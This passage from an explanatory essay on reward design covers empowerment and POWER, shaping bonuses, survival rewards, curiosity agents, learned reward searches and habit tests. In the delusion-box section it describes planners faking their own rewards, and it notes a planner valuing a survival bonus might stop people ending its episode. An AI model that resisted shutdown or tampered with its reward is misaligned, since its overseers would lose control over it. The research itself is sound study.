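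Turner and colleagues give cases where the two measures differ more seriously. In one, empowerment depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even. Suppose a corridor leads to two rooms, and an agent that enters either room must return to the corridor at the next step. After one step it could be in either room, so it has 1 bit of empowerment. After two steps it must be back in the corridor, so it has none. Its empowerment keeps alternating between these values as the number of steps increases. POWER uses the agent's discount factor instead of a fixed number of steps, and it converges to about 0.58 as the discount factor approaches 1.

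Empowerment can also give two states the same score even when one offers more control over what happens along the way. Suppose an agent passes through one of two middle states and ends in one of two final states. In the first environment, the left middle state always leads to the left final state, and the right middle state to the right final state. In the second, the agent chooses the middle and final states separately. In both environments, the agent can reach two states after one step and two after two steps, so empowerment is 1 bit. But if the left middle state and the right final state each carry a reward, the agent can collect both only in the second environment.

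Turner and colleagues accept that empowerment could be repaired, perhaps by measuring the agent's influence over whole paths instead of single observations. In this example, that would give 1 bit in the first environment and 2 bits in the second. They still think POWER suits these models better because it is defined in terms of value.

One weakness of POWER is that it assumes the agent always finds the best policy. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy has you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to conclude that you have the power to win the lottery. They propose a variant that uses the best policy the agent knows about. *Empowerment* similarly distinguishes an agent's actual empowerment from the agent's estimate of it, which is based on its own model of the world.

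### Control as a reward and as a potential

In the key-and-chest example, the agent in the key room can either stay or open the chest, so it has 1 bit of one-step empowerment. Opening the chest ends the episode and leaves the agent with none. If a designer rewards the agent with w points per bit at each step, every step that ends in the key room earns w. This is the plain bonus from the earlier example, so if w is large enough, the agent never opens the chest. *Empowerment* acknowledges more generally that an algorithm that maximises empowerment won't seek out a goal state with low empowerment, even if people want it to.

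Rewarding POWER has the same drawback. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. With independent random rewards and no discounting, the second action is better with probability 2/3, but a system rewarded for POWER would take the first.

The designer can instead use empowerment or POWER as a potential. The theorem of Ng and colleagues holds for any score given to states, so under its usual conditions, neither measure changes the best policy when used this way.

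We can calculate POWER in the key-and-chest example by treating the finished episode as a state where the agent stays forever and drawing a reward between 0 and 1 for each of the three states. The finished episode has a POWER of 1/2. The key room has a POWER of 2/3, because the agent can settle in the better of two states. The start room, one step further away, has a POWER of 0.65. Subtracting 1/2 from each figure and multiplying by 60 gives potentials of 0, 10 and 9, which equal the planner's values for the chest.

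The factor of 60 relies on our knowledge that the chest is worth 10. A designer could work out the ratio of 9 to 10 without knowing what was in the chest, because it reflects only the start room's distance from the choice that the key room offers.

The match fails when the environment offers options that the task doesn't need. Suppose a second door in the start room leads to a hall with nine alcoves. The agent can move freely among the alcoves but can't leave the hall. The hall has a POWER of 0.9, or 24 on the same scale.

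| Plan from the start room | Scores added as a plain reward | Scores used as potentials |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the hall for ever | 240 | 0 − start room's potential |
| Fetch the key and open the chest | 10 + 9 = 19 | 9 − start room's potential |

When the score is used as a plain reward, the agent heads for the hall. As a potential, the score leaves the chest better by exactly 9, as it was without shaping. The agent may still waste time in the hall early in training, because it gains 21.6 at once on entering and loses this only gradually, at 2.4 for each step it stays.

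This safety is a drawback for a designer who doesn't yet know the task. Without a task reward, potential-based shaping gives every policy the same total reward, so the system has nothing to learn from it. To train a system for control in advance, the designer has to make control the goal, at least temporarily.

Whose control the designer rewards also matters. *Empowerment* reports that when several agents each maximise their own empowerment, in some settings all of them end up with a lot of it, and in others one can gain only at another's expense. Turner and colleagues cite games in which agents were helpful when they maximised a human player's empowerment and hostile when they minimised it.

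### Paying a robot to stay upright

Rewarding empowerment also rewards survival indirectly. Klyubin and colleagues suggest treating all actions as having the same effect once a predator has eaten the agent, so the agent's empowerment drops to zero. Designers of simulated walking tasks usually reward survival directly.

In Gymnasium's *Humanoid*, a two-legged robot has to walk forward as fast as possible without falling over. On each step, it earns by default 5 points if its torso is between 1 and 2 metres high, plus 1.25 points for each metre per second of forward speed. Staying upright earns as much as moving at 4 metres per second. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps but ends early if the torso leaves that height range. A robot that stands still for the full episode earns about 5,000 points, while one that runs at 2 metres per second and falls after 500 steps earns about 3,750. The example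 in mjlab's *Rewards* also includes an "alive" term, with a weight of 1.

One reason to add such a bonus is that *Humanoid* deducts points for forceful movements, up to about 0.27 per step if every joint works at full strength. Without the bonus, a robot that was exerting itself but not yet moving forward could avoid further deductions by falling over and ending the episode.

A constant reward at every step affects how long an agent tries to survive if the agent can end the episode. A reward of +1 per step favors longer episodes, and −1 favors shorter ones. If the episode can't end, the constant adds the same total to every policy, so it doesn't change which policy is best. Burda and colleagues note that in the Atari game *Breakout*, where the player keeps a ball in the air to knock out bricks, a reward of +1 for every step alive is enough to produce a high score.

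A planner would not need the bonus. If a robot earned points only for speed and ran at 2 metres per second, each further step would be worth 2.5 points, so a planner would avoid falling for as long as there were steps left. On the last step it would have nothing left to protect, and it would throw itself forward if that made it any faster, as sprinters do at the finishing line. With the survival bonus, it would do so only if the dive added more than 4 metres per second, because falling would cost it 5 points. (Before version 5 of *Humanoid*, a bug paid the bonus even on steps when the robot had fallen, so the dive would have cost nothing.)

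A designer who wanted to discourage falling without making survival a goal could use potential-based shaping. If every upright state has a potential of 100, a fallen robot has a potential of 0, and the discount factor is 0.99, the shaping reward is −1 for each upright step and −100 for a fall. The discounted total is −100 whether the robot stands forever or falls at once, so it gains from staying up only if it earns other rewards while upright.

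### Survival learned from curiosity

Burda and colleagues trained agents on games with a prediction-error bonus as the only reward. If reward stops when the player dies, any positive reward becomes a reward for staying alive, which would have biased the experiment. So they removed the signal that marks the end of an episode. After the player died, the game started again and the agent went on collecting reward.

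The agents avoided dying anyway. Burda and colleagues explain that death returned them to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. In *Breakout*, for example, the pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated as the ball knocks them out, and losing all the lives restores the original wall.

This incentive can be strong. Suppose unfamiliar parts of a game earn 1 per step, and the opening earns nothing and takes 20 steps to cross. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in unfamiliar territory is worth 10, while dying and crossing the opening again is worth 0.9²⁰ × 10, or about 1.2. To avoid dying, the agent would accept any unrewarded detour shorter than 20 steps, even though its reward has no term for survival.

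In two-player *Pong*, giving both players the same training produced longer and longer rallies, until they were so long that they broke the software running the game. Agents rewarded for length of play might have done much the same.

The explanation implies that these agents would stop avoiding death if it were no longer dull. If every restart led to a new level, they would lose no reward by dying, and if new levels were more surprising than the current one, they would earn the most reward by dying often. Burda and colleagues' explanation fits what their agents did, but changing what follows a death would test it more directly. Their agents were neural networks adjusted by trial and error, so avoiding death may have been a trained habit rather than the result of planning.

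### Planners that can fake their own rewards

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examines what happens to idealised planners with unlimited computing power and different goals when they can be tampered with. A "delusion box" lets an agent alter its observations before they reach it, and the environment can rewrite the agent's program, which in effect kills it. The paper compares four planners with a fifth whose only goal is to keep its original program.

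| What the planner values | What it does with the delusion box | How it compares with the survival agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Sets its reward to the maximum | Behaves identically, in a simplified case |
| Reaching a goal | Fakes the observations that count as success | Depends on the goal; it may look for a safe place first |
| Correct predictions | Shows itself a predictable sequence | Behaves similarly, but can't see threats coming |
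| Knowledge | Doesn't rely on it | Tries to survive, but also explores |

The planner that values reward can keep its reward at the maximum for as long as it controls the box, and only losing its program can end this. It therefore receives full reward exactly when its program is intact, as the survival agent does. Ring and Orseau argue this for a simplified case in which the agent already knows its environment, the environment can replace it only with one simple program that earns nothing, and the agent can still see the world while it fakes its reward. They expect real systems to behave similarly under reasonable conditions, but that is an extrapolation.

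The planner that values knowledge also has to survive, because a broken program learns nothing. It must also act, because an intact agent that sits still learns nothing either. The box doesn't help it, because observations it makes up give it no information about the world outside. Ring and Orseau conclude that this kind of agent may be the best suited to general intelligence. However, their environments contain no randomness, so they lack the noise that trapped some of the knowledge-seeking agents in *AIXIjs*.

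*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* replies that an agent can avoid deceiving itself if its utility depends on its model of the environment rather than directly on its observations, because it then gains nothing by faking an observation. This requires an accurate model, but the essay argues that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. An agent with model-based utility would no longer turn into a pure survival agent, but like Omohundro's chess robot, it would still have reason to stay on while it had work to do.

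### Subgoals of a bonus

In these examples, a designer rewards one thing and the agent pursues others as means to it. Ring and Orseau's survival agent benefits from learning about its environment, as long as it can do so safely, because this helps it foresee danger. But if it comes to believe that some action would briefly delete its program, it will never try that action again, so it will not find out if the danger passes. The planner that values knowledge, by contrast, protects itself so that it can keep learning.

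Survival can therefore be part of the goal in one system and a means in another, and the same is true of knowledge. This partly answers whether subgoals and shaping terms are the same kind of thing. A designer can reward an agent for staying alive, or the agent can learn to stay alive because doing so helps it earn some other reward. The convergence thesis does not restrict where a final goal comes from, so it applies to an agent that has taken a bonus as its goal just as it applies to one that plays chess. A capable planner that valued *Humanoid*'s 5 points per step for their own sake would have a reason to stop people from ending the episode, although the designers added those points to help a robot learn to walk.

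## Whose means a bonus serves: searching for good reward functions

Designers add bonuses because they expect them to help, but they usually choose them by intuition. Singh and colleagues instead tried many reward functions on the same learning agent and kept the one under which it did best by a separate measure. Such a search selects a bonus for its effects on that measure, even if the agent has no information about those effects.

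### The optimal reward framework

The framework has four parts:

- a *fitness measure*, which gives a number to an agent's whole lifetime, such as how many meals it ate
- a range of environments, with a probability for each
- an agent, including its learning algorithm and its limitations
- a set of reward functions that the agent could use

The *optimal reward function* is the one that gives this agent the highest average fitness across the environments. The agent tries only to maximise its reward. The set always includes a function that rewards fitness directly, for example with 1 point per meal, so the optimal one can never do worse. If it does better, its rewards must differ from fitness.

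The framework nests one search inside another. The outer search, by a designer or by evolution, looks for a reward function over many lifetimes, so it can only exploit what the environments have in common. The inner search is the agent's own learning, which looks for good behaviour within a single lifetime and picks up details such as where the food is. In the key-and-chest example, the outer search would fill in the reward column of the table, and the agent would then work out the value column.

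### Learning to open empty boxes

In the main experiment, an agent lives on a 6 × 6 grid divided into four rooms by barriers with gaps. Two of the four corners hold boxes, which gives six possible environments. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens a box, the box stays half-open for one step and then opens fully, and the food escapes, so the agent has to eat on the step immediately after opening. An open box has a 10% chance of closing at each step. Fitness is the number of meals.

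Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions. Each assigned a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes, regardless of the agent's location. The agent learned by updating a table of action values, with a discount factor of 0.99. In one version of the experiment, a lifetime lasted 10,000 steps and closed boxes contained food throughout. In the other, a lifetime lasted 20,000 steps and there was no food for the first 10,000.

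The table shows the winning reward functions, and the best one that paid only for eating in the version with delayed food.

| Situation | Winner, food throughout | Winner, delayed food | Best that paid only for eating, delayed food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, other box closed | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, other open | 0.2 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
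| Hungry, one box half-open, other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box open, other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

Both winners reward opening a box, although fitness counts only meals. In the version with delayed food, this reward is a smaller penalty. A hungry agent loses 0.05 on most steps but only 0.01 on a step when a box is half-open, so opening boxes is the best thing it can do over the first 10,000 steps. It learns where the boxes are and how to reach them, so it is ready when the food arrives. An agent that earns reward only for eating loses 0.01 on each of those steps, whatever it does, so it learns nothing about boxes from its rewards.

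The small penalties for hunger also help. The agent's initial estimates are close to zero, so each action it tries turns out worse than expected, and it moves on to actions it hasn't tried. This has the same effect as starting with optimistic beliefs.

An agent rewarded only for eating tended to wait beside one box until it closed. With the winning reward function, the agent ran back and forth between the boxes and ate from both, which gave it more meals in most environments. Some other reward functions kept both boxes open even more of the time, but their agents didn't stop to eat. The search had to balance the reward for opening boxes against the reward for eating.

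Singh and colleagues chose the 10% chance of closing so that running between the boxes would usually beat waiting for one to close. An open box takes ten steps to close on average, and the trip between boxes usually takes fewer. The experiment therefore shows that a search that counts only food can produce a reward for manipulating objects, but not how often such a search would do so.

### Exploring for ever

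The second experiment used an agent that plans. A bird searches the ends of three corridors for a worm and can see the worm only on reaching it. After each meal, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other corridors. The bird learns a model of its surroundings and always follows the best plan according to that model. But the model assumes that the bird's current observation contains everything relevant, so it can't represent which corridors the bird has just checked.

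Singh and colleagues searched over combinations of two rewards, one for eating and one for taking an action the bird hadn't recently taken in its current position. The best combination weighted the second reward at 0.989 and eating at 0.147. Over 10,000 steps, birds with this reward ate 409 worms on average. Birds that acted at random ate 61, and birds rewarded only for eating ate about one, because their model kept predicting worms where they had found them before.

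Unlike the curiosity bonuses in earlier examples, this one should never fade, because there is always another worm to find.

### A difference of degree

Reinforcement learning researchers often contrast intrinsic reward, for activities such as exploring, with extrinsic reward, for results such as food. Singh and colleagues argue that both emerge from the same search and differ only in how directly the rewarded behaviour leads to fitness. Sex contributes more directly to an animal's reproductive success than childhood play does, but both only make success more likely. In the boxes experiment, eating produces fitness immediately, and opening a box does so one step later.

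On this view, we can't divide the reward function neatly into the designer's real goal and the bonuses that serve it. Even the reward for eating differs from fitness. Every meal adds 1 to fitness, but the winning reward functions give more reward for a meal when the other box is open.

The boxes also illustrate why Singh and colleagues warn against confusing intrinsic reward with learned value, or *secondary reward*. The winning function rewards the agent for a half-open box from the first step of its life, in every environment. The value of standing next to a particular corner is secondary because the agent has to learn it, and it depends on where the boxes are. The agent would gradually stop valuing that corner if it stopped earning reward there, but the reward for opening a box stays the same however often the box is empty.

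This is why Singh and colleagues think potential-based shaping, which works like an initial belief, can't do the same job. The best reward for the bird had to change its behaviour permanently, but over 10,000 steps without food, learning could wear away an initial interest in boxes before any food appeared. They also point out that leaving the best policy unchanged is of limited use to an agent that will never find it because its life is too short or its model can't represent the problem.

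### Why a limited agent needs a different goal

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that giving an agent a different goal from the designer's own helps when the agent is limited, and that the best goal depends on those limits.

They tested this by varying how far ahead the bird could plan. This time it could see the worm, but a bird that looks only three steps ahead gets no guidance from a worm six steps away. For each planning depth, they searched for the best mixture of the reward for eating and an added reward for taking actions it hadn't taken recently. A bird that didn't plan at all acted randomly, so no reward could help it. At a depth of eight or more, the bird could always plan a route to the worm, and the designer's reward for eating was the best. At depths in between, the added reward helped a great deal, in some cases as much as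 at least two extra steps of planning.

The key-and-chest example shows the same pattern. Suppose the agent can also wait in the start room, and it earns a bonus of 2 for entering or staying in the key room.

| How far ahead the agent looks | Without the bonus | With a bonus of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One step | Sees no reward from the start room, so it moves at random | Goes to the key room (2 against 0), then opens the chest (10 against 2) |
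| Two steps | Goes to the key room, then opens the chest | Goes to the key room and never opens the chest |

With the bonus, an agent that looks two steps ahead compares opening the chest now, which is worth 10, with staying for one step and then opening it, which is worth 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11, so it stays. It makes the same comparison at every step, so it always plans to open the chest next and never does. The bonus helps an agent that plans slightly less well, but this agent would have opened the chest without it.

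Agents with different limits need different rewards. Sorg and colleagues tested three more birds, whose models were wrong in different ways, and measured how many worms they ate per step.

| What the agent's model can't represent | With the designer's reward | With the best reward found | Reference for a very good agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which corridors it has already checked | 0.00001 | 0.075 | 0.115 |
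| Which of two squares in a dark room it is in | 0.014 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| That a fan always blows away from the worm | 0.034 | 0.081 | 0.083 |

In the last two cases, the best reward included a large penalty for entering places that the agent's model predicted badly, and a small bonus for actions it had rarely tried. Without the penalty, the agent kept walking in and out of the dark room on the same side, expecting to come out on the other. The penalty made it take the long way round. The penalty is nearly the reverse of a curiosity bonus for prediction error, which would have drawn the agent into the dark room. The reward found for the dark room also worked well in the fan environment, and vice versa.

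They also tested a standard problem they hadn't built, in which a jointed arm has to swing its tip above a line. Adding a reward for the height of the tip helped at every level of detail in the agent's representation except the coarsest. But in all these experiments, people chose which features the reward could use, with the agent's limits in mind, and the search only set the weights.

Sorg and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that the advantage disappears for an agent without limits, because it can maximise the designer's own objective. Singh and colleagues mention that the economists Samuelson and Swinkels make a similar argument about evolution. They argue that someone who fully understood how the world works would do best to want only descendants, but for anyone else it can be better to value eating and sex directly.

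A bonus therefore substitutes for planning that the agent can't do. A planner that understood the boxes would open them to eat, but the learner in the experiment opens them because that earns reward. The search selected that reward because opening boxes leads to eating.

### Searches with less human input

Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*, searched over short programs instead of weights. Each program combined up to seven operations, such as neural networks, memory buffers and comparisons, to turn the agent's experience into a bonus. About 52,000 programs remained after they removed duplicates and programs that couldn't work. They tested half of these, in an order based on the score they predicted from each program's operations.

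Only about 0.5% of the programs did significantly better than the rest. The best one, which uses five operations, trains a network to predict the agent's last action from the resulting state, and gives a bonus when the network's predictions for the old and new states differ greatly. Since the network learns to imitate the agent's policy, the bonus roughly rewards moving between situations in which the agent tends to act differently. Thirteen of the top sixteen programs were variants of this one, which Alet and colleagues believe nobody had proposed before.

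They ran the search in a simple grid world and then tested the sixteen best programs on two simulated robots. On the hopping robot, average reward was 589 to 651 with these programs, 628 to 693 with published methods, and 319 to 525 with constant or random bonuses. The transfer is impressive because the robots observe and move differently from the agent in the grid world. However, the fitness measure in the grid world was the number of different squares visited, so the researchers had already decided that exploration was worth rewarding, and the search found an efficient way to do it.

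Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, used only task reward as the fitness measure. Their reward function is a neural network that takes as input the agent's entire lifetime so far. An agent starts each lifetime with a random policy and learns only from this network's rewards. The training method calculates how a small change in the rewards would have changed what the agent learned, then adjusts the network so that later agents collect more task reward over their lifetimes.

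One of their environments closely resembles the key and the chest. An agent must collect a key before it can open any of three boxes, but collecting the key earns no task reward. Agents trained on the task reward alone never learned to open a box. Agents trained on the learned reward function, which encouraged them to collect the key, came close to the best possible performance.

In another environment, objects A, B and C had rewards that stayed fixed during a lifetime but changed between lifetimes. The reward for A lay between −1 and 1, for B between −0.5 and 0, and for C between 0 and 0.5. The learned reward led the agent to visit A and C in its first episodes, then return repeatedly to whichever was better, and avoid B throughout. A planner would do the same, because B can never be better than C and so isn't worth testing. A plain novelty bonus would have rewarded visiting B as well.

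The learned rewards also helped agents that weren't part of the search, including ones with reversed controls or a different learning algorithm. Two methods that transferred a trained policy instead of a reward did poorly with reversed controls, although one of them was better than the learned reward when nothing changed. Zheng and colleagues explain that a reward captures what to do, while a policy captures how to do it.

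More recent searches use language models. *R^2E* (2026) describes a cycle introduced by the system Eureka, in which a language model writes a reward function, an agent trains on it, and the model uses the results to write a better one. *RDA* (2026) extends the framework of Singh and colleagues by replacing fitness with a score for how well the agent's behaviour matches an instruction. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) addresses a harder problem, in which the search must choose what the agent observes as well as what it is rewarded for, starting only from a measure of success over whole runs. Other searches keep the reward fixed and look for a better rule for learning from it. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) reports that one such rule, DiscoRL, matched or beat human-designed methods on several sets of games.

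Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, searched a small set of reward functions that are easy to interpret. The agent has four "needs", which it relieves by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, and opening or closing a door or box. Each need starts half full. The bonus at each step is the fall in

w₁h₁² + w₂h₂² + w₃h₃² + w₄h₄²

where h is the size of each need and w its weight. The search set the weights, how much each event relieves a need, and how fast the need returns.

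Two search methods each tried 120 candidates on two tasks involving keys and doors. The table compares the best reward from the first method, an evolutionary algorithm, with three alternatives. The figures are success rates averaged over all of training.

| Reward | DoorKey (used in the search) | UnlockPickup (used in the search) | KeyCorridor (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.29 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
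| Added novelty bonus | 0.60 | 0.006 | 0.06 |
| Added bonus from the search | 0.84 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Added hand-designed bonus | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.77 |

The searched bonus transferred well to an unseen task, although this is only one task. The hand-designed bonus did better there, but it differed from the searched one in two ways, and the experiment can't separate their effects. It rewarded only exploring, picking up a key and opening the locked door, and it included a need to open the door that kept growing until the agent did so. Metoyer suggests, but hasn't tested, that the searched bonus ran out too soon because it rewards only the first door the agent opens in an episode, and KeyCorridor has several.

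### A designer's means and a learner's end

These searches suggest that a bonus, unlike a subgoal, is a means for the designer but an end for the learner. The designer wants the box open for the sake of the food, but rewards the learner for opening it whether or not it gets the food. "End" here means what the learning algorithm maximises. A trained system might or might not come to value the bonus for its own sake.

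A reward that evolution produced can be a means even if evolution has no purposes, because the framework requires only selection. A reward for opening boxes persists because agents that have it eat more, and this explains why the reward exists whether or not anyone intended it.

If this account is right, a bonus should behave like a subgoal for the outer search and like a final goal for the agent. A planner drops a subgoal when its beliefs change or when the subgoal stops being useful. Similarly, the outer search would discard a reward for opening boxes if boxes never held food, but the agent can't discard it.

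#### When the designer is wrong

Suppose a designer uses the winning reward for delayed food, but the food never arrives. The agent will keep running from box to box for the rest of its life, because opening one carries a penalty of 0.01 instead of 0.05. It already does this for the first 10,000 steps of the experiment, and its experience up to that point is the same whether or not the designer is right about the food. A planner that learned that the boxes would always be empty would stop opening them.

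Metoyer tested a mistake of this kind. After the search, he added an action that set all four needs to zero without penalty, and trained new agents with the winning reward on DoorKey. Their average success rate fell from 0.83 to 0.14, below the 0.29 that other agents reached with the task reward alone. Only 4 of 20 agents learned to solve the task reliably, compared with all 20 without the new action.

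The reason is probably how the reward function calculates the bonus. The weights are about 0.55, 0.63, 0.97 and 0.41, and each need starts at 0.5, so emptying all four at the start gives 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64, the largest bonus the agent can get over a whole episode. Normally the agent has to get it in pieces, including about 0.16 for its first pickup and 0.10 for its first door or box. After a reset, the needs for picking up, dropping and opening are empty and don't return, so the agent gets no bonus for finding the key or opening the door, and the bonus no longer guides it to the task.

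The damage was to the agents' learning. An agent could still have pressed the reset button once and then solved the task, and late in training the agents pressed it on only 7.9% of steps, less often than if they had chosen at random among the seven actions. Metoyer publicly registered the prediction of a collapse before running the test, which makes the result more convincing, but he tested only one reward function on one task.

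The search couldn't have prevented this, because it never included the reset button. Metoyer recommends adding any foreseeable exploits to the search environments. Another remedy, from Sorg, Lewis and Singh's *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010), is to keep adjusting the reward function while the agent is using it. In both cases the correction comes from a process outside the agent's own pursuit of reward that still has access to the designer's objective.

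Singh and colleagues agree with the standard advice that designers shouldn't use rewards to tell an agent how to achieve something, and cite the bicycle that circled its goal. Their winning rewards do contain such knowledge, but they were selected by a search through thousands of alternatives that removed the ones that failed.

#### When the bonus fades to zero

Designers often reduce a bonus during training until only the task reward is left. The bonus can still be a final goal for the learner while it lasts, because the designer is the one who removes it, usually on a fixed schedule.

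The schedule that Alet and colleagues found is a good example. They searched 2,500 ways of combining a bonus i with a task reward r, and the best was

training reward = [ (1 + i − t/T) × i + (t/T) × r ] / (1 + i)

where t/T is the fraction of the agent's lifetime that has passed. With a bonus of 0.1 and a task reward of 1, the training reward is 0.1 at the start, which is all bonus. Halfway through it is 0.51, and at the end it is 0.92, of which the bonus contributes only 0.009. The agent therefore starts with exploration as its whole objective and ends with almost none. The clock determines the change, regardless of what the agent has learned.

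Fading out a bad bonus can limit the damage but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose the key-room bonus falls steadily from 2 to 0 during training, and the agent always responds to its current size. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in the key room is better until the bonus drops to 1, halfway through. With a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold is 0.1, so the agent ignores the chest for 95% of the fading period.

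A bonus can also fade too soon. If the reward for opening boxes had faded over the first 10,000 steps, it would have reached zero just as the food arrived. For the bird that searches for worms, any fading would be a mistake.

The learned rewards of Zheng and colleagues fade in a more sophisticated way. In one environment, an agent had 200 episodes to find an invisible goal that stayed in the same place throughout the agent's lifetime. The learned reward encouraged the agent to visit new places until it found the goal, then to keep returning to it. Novelty and prediction-error bonuses, by contrast, kept encouraging exploration after the agent had found the goal. In another environment, the best object changed every 250 episodes. There, the learned reward began to penalise the agent's preferred object a few episodes before each change, which made the agent less committed and quicker to adapt.

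Such an agent stops exploring once it finds the goal, as a planner would, but it stops because its reward function was learned over many lifetimes that each had only one goal. If a new environment contained a second, better goal, we would expect the reward to still stop encouraging exploration after the first. A planner that was told about the second goal would have a reason to look for it.

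## How to tell a subgoal from a built-in motive in a trained system

An agent may fetch a key as an end in itself or only to open something, and watching it fetch the key won't show which. Psychologists faced the same difficulty with animals that explored for no obvious reward.

### Curiosity and hunger

Hull's theory, as Singh and colleagues describe it, implies that animals learn to find exploring rewarding because it has led to things they need, such as food. If so, young animals should not care about exploring until they have often found food that way, and older ones should lose interest if exploring stops leading to food.

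Young animals don't fit the first prediction, as Berlyne argued in *Curiosidad y exploración* (1970), the Spanish translation of a 1966 review. According to the encyclopedia article *Stimulation Drives*, infant rhesus monkeys handle objects within days of birth. By two to three months, they learn simple problems when the only reward is something to handle. Animals that spend their first months in darkness later press a lever for light unusually often, although they have had no chance to associate light with anything else.

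The second prediction fails too. Monkeys will hold a spring-loaded door open for several hours a day, day after day, to watch a lively scene, and they will handle mechanical devices throughout a ten-hour session.

A rat gradually loses interest in a new object over a few minutes, and becomes interested again when the experimenter puts in a different one. This loss of interest differs from the one Hull's theory predicts, because nothing about food has changed. To test whether a rat explores to relieve hunger, an experimenter has to change how much exploring relieves it.

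If animals explored in order to find food, they should explore more when hungry. About twenty studies of rats conflict on this, partly because many measured how much the rats moved rather than how much they investigated. *Stimulation Drives* concludes that hunger probably does increase curiosity, but that this doesn't make curiosity a by-product of hunger, since two built-in drives can influence each other. The reward functions that performed best in Singh and colleagues' boxes experiment similarly rewarded an agent directly for opening a box, by an amount that depended on whether it was hungry.

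Showing that a motive is built in also doesn't show what the system is motivated to seek. *Stimulation Drives* argues for a drive for stimulation over a drive for knowledge. Monkeys in the dark will press a lever for a flash of light, and they watch a film for longer when it is in colour, in focus and the right way up, even though its content is the same. Berlyne's preliminary results suggest the opposite for people. Replacing a blurred picture with a clear version of it was a better reward than replacing it with a different clear picture, which suggests that people wanted the information they lacked.

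### Emptying the chest

Suppose we empty the chest and tell the agent before it sets out. A planner whose only goal is the chest would have accepted any penalty below 9 to enter the key room, but now it will accept none.

A second planner also values a bonus of 0.5 for every step that ends in the key room. Before the change, it would accept any fee below 9.5. Both planners then fetch the key and open the chest immediately, so they are hard to tell apart. After the change, the second planner will still accept any fee below 5, because staying in the key room forever is worth 5 to it. The fee an agent will still accept after the change measures how much it values the key apart from the chest.

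A learner without a model of its environment complicates the test. Suppose training on the task reward alone has left it with estimates of 9 for going to the key room and 10 for opening the chest. Our message doesn't change these numbers, so the learner has to find out by trying. Suppose also that it can't wait in the key room, that each experience moves an estimate halfway to the latest evidence, and that a second door leads to a coin worth 1. The learner makes six useless trips to the chest before its estimate for the key room falls below 1 and it takes the coin.

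If training had also given a bonus of 2 for entering the key room, and kept giving it, the estimate would level off at 2 and the learner would never switch to the coin. Continued experience can therefore tell a stored estimate from a bonus, just as Hull's second prediction would have told a learned interest in exploring from a built-in one.

Many trained systems have stopped learning by the time people test them, so a routine fixed by training will continue whatever happens to the chest. We can detect such a routine by changing something else, such as the key's location.

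| System | We tell it that the chest is empty | It finds the chest empty many times | We move the key but leave the chest full, and tell it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner that wants only the chest | Ignores the key | Ignores the key | Goes to the new place |
| Planner that wants the key for its own sake | Fetches the key | Fetches the key | Goes to the new place |
| Learner with stored estimates and no bonus | Fetches the key at first | Stops | Goes to the old place at first |
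| Fixed routine | Fetches the key | Fetches the key | Goes to the old place |

No single column identifies all four systems. A fixed routine looks the same as a planner that values the key until the key moves.

### Outcome devaluation and habit

Psychologists have run a version of the first test since the early 1980s. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes how a hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then makes the pellets less attractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill of them or by pairing them with a drug that causes nausea. Finally, the rat gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivers food, so the rat can't learn anything new during the test. If it presses less, it must know that pressing leads to pellets and have taken into account that it no longer wants them.

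A good test also needs a comparison, because a full animal may simply be less active. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice drank one flavour of a liquid food for 45 minutes before each test. On one day it was the flavour they had earned by pressing, and on another it was a different flavour. After limited training, mice pressed less after drinking the flavour they had earned than after drinking the other one.

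After long training, rats often keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want. Researchers call this a *habit*, meaning that the lever or the cage triggers the response regardless of the food's current value. According to one common theory, a goal-directed system and a habit system both control behaviour, and repetition shifts control towards the habit system. A rat that keeps pressing in a devaluation test might therefore like pressing levers for its own sake, or it might be pressing automatically, without wanting anything from it.

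In people, habits have been surprisingly difficult to produce this way. Before de Wit and colleagues reported five unsuccessful attempts, only one experimental study had found that longer training made people less sensitive to devaluation. In one of these attempts, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal to avoid an electric shock to the wrist. Some had 6 training trials and others had 99. The experimenters disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that they would get no more shocks there, which is close to emptying the chest and saying so. The extra training did not make the students more likely to keep pressing the useless pedal.

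Two later replications by other groups found that most participants ignored devaluation after both short and long training. The researchers concluded that the task was so good at creating habits that a single day of training was enough. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected instead that the participants still wanted the food. The participants were full, but they could keep what they earned and eat it later. So Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the food with money, and devalued one outcome by making it cost the participants money.

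Among the 107 people in their main analysis, three days of training produced no more habit-like behaviour than one day. Most people adjusted to the change. Those who didn't were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions or been less affected by the devaluation. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found a similar link with the effectiveness of devaluation in unplanned reanalyses of data from the two replications.

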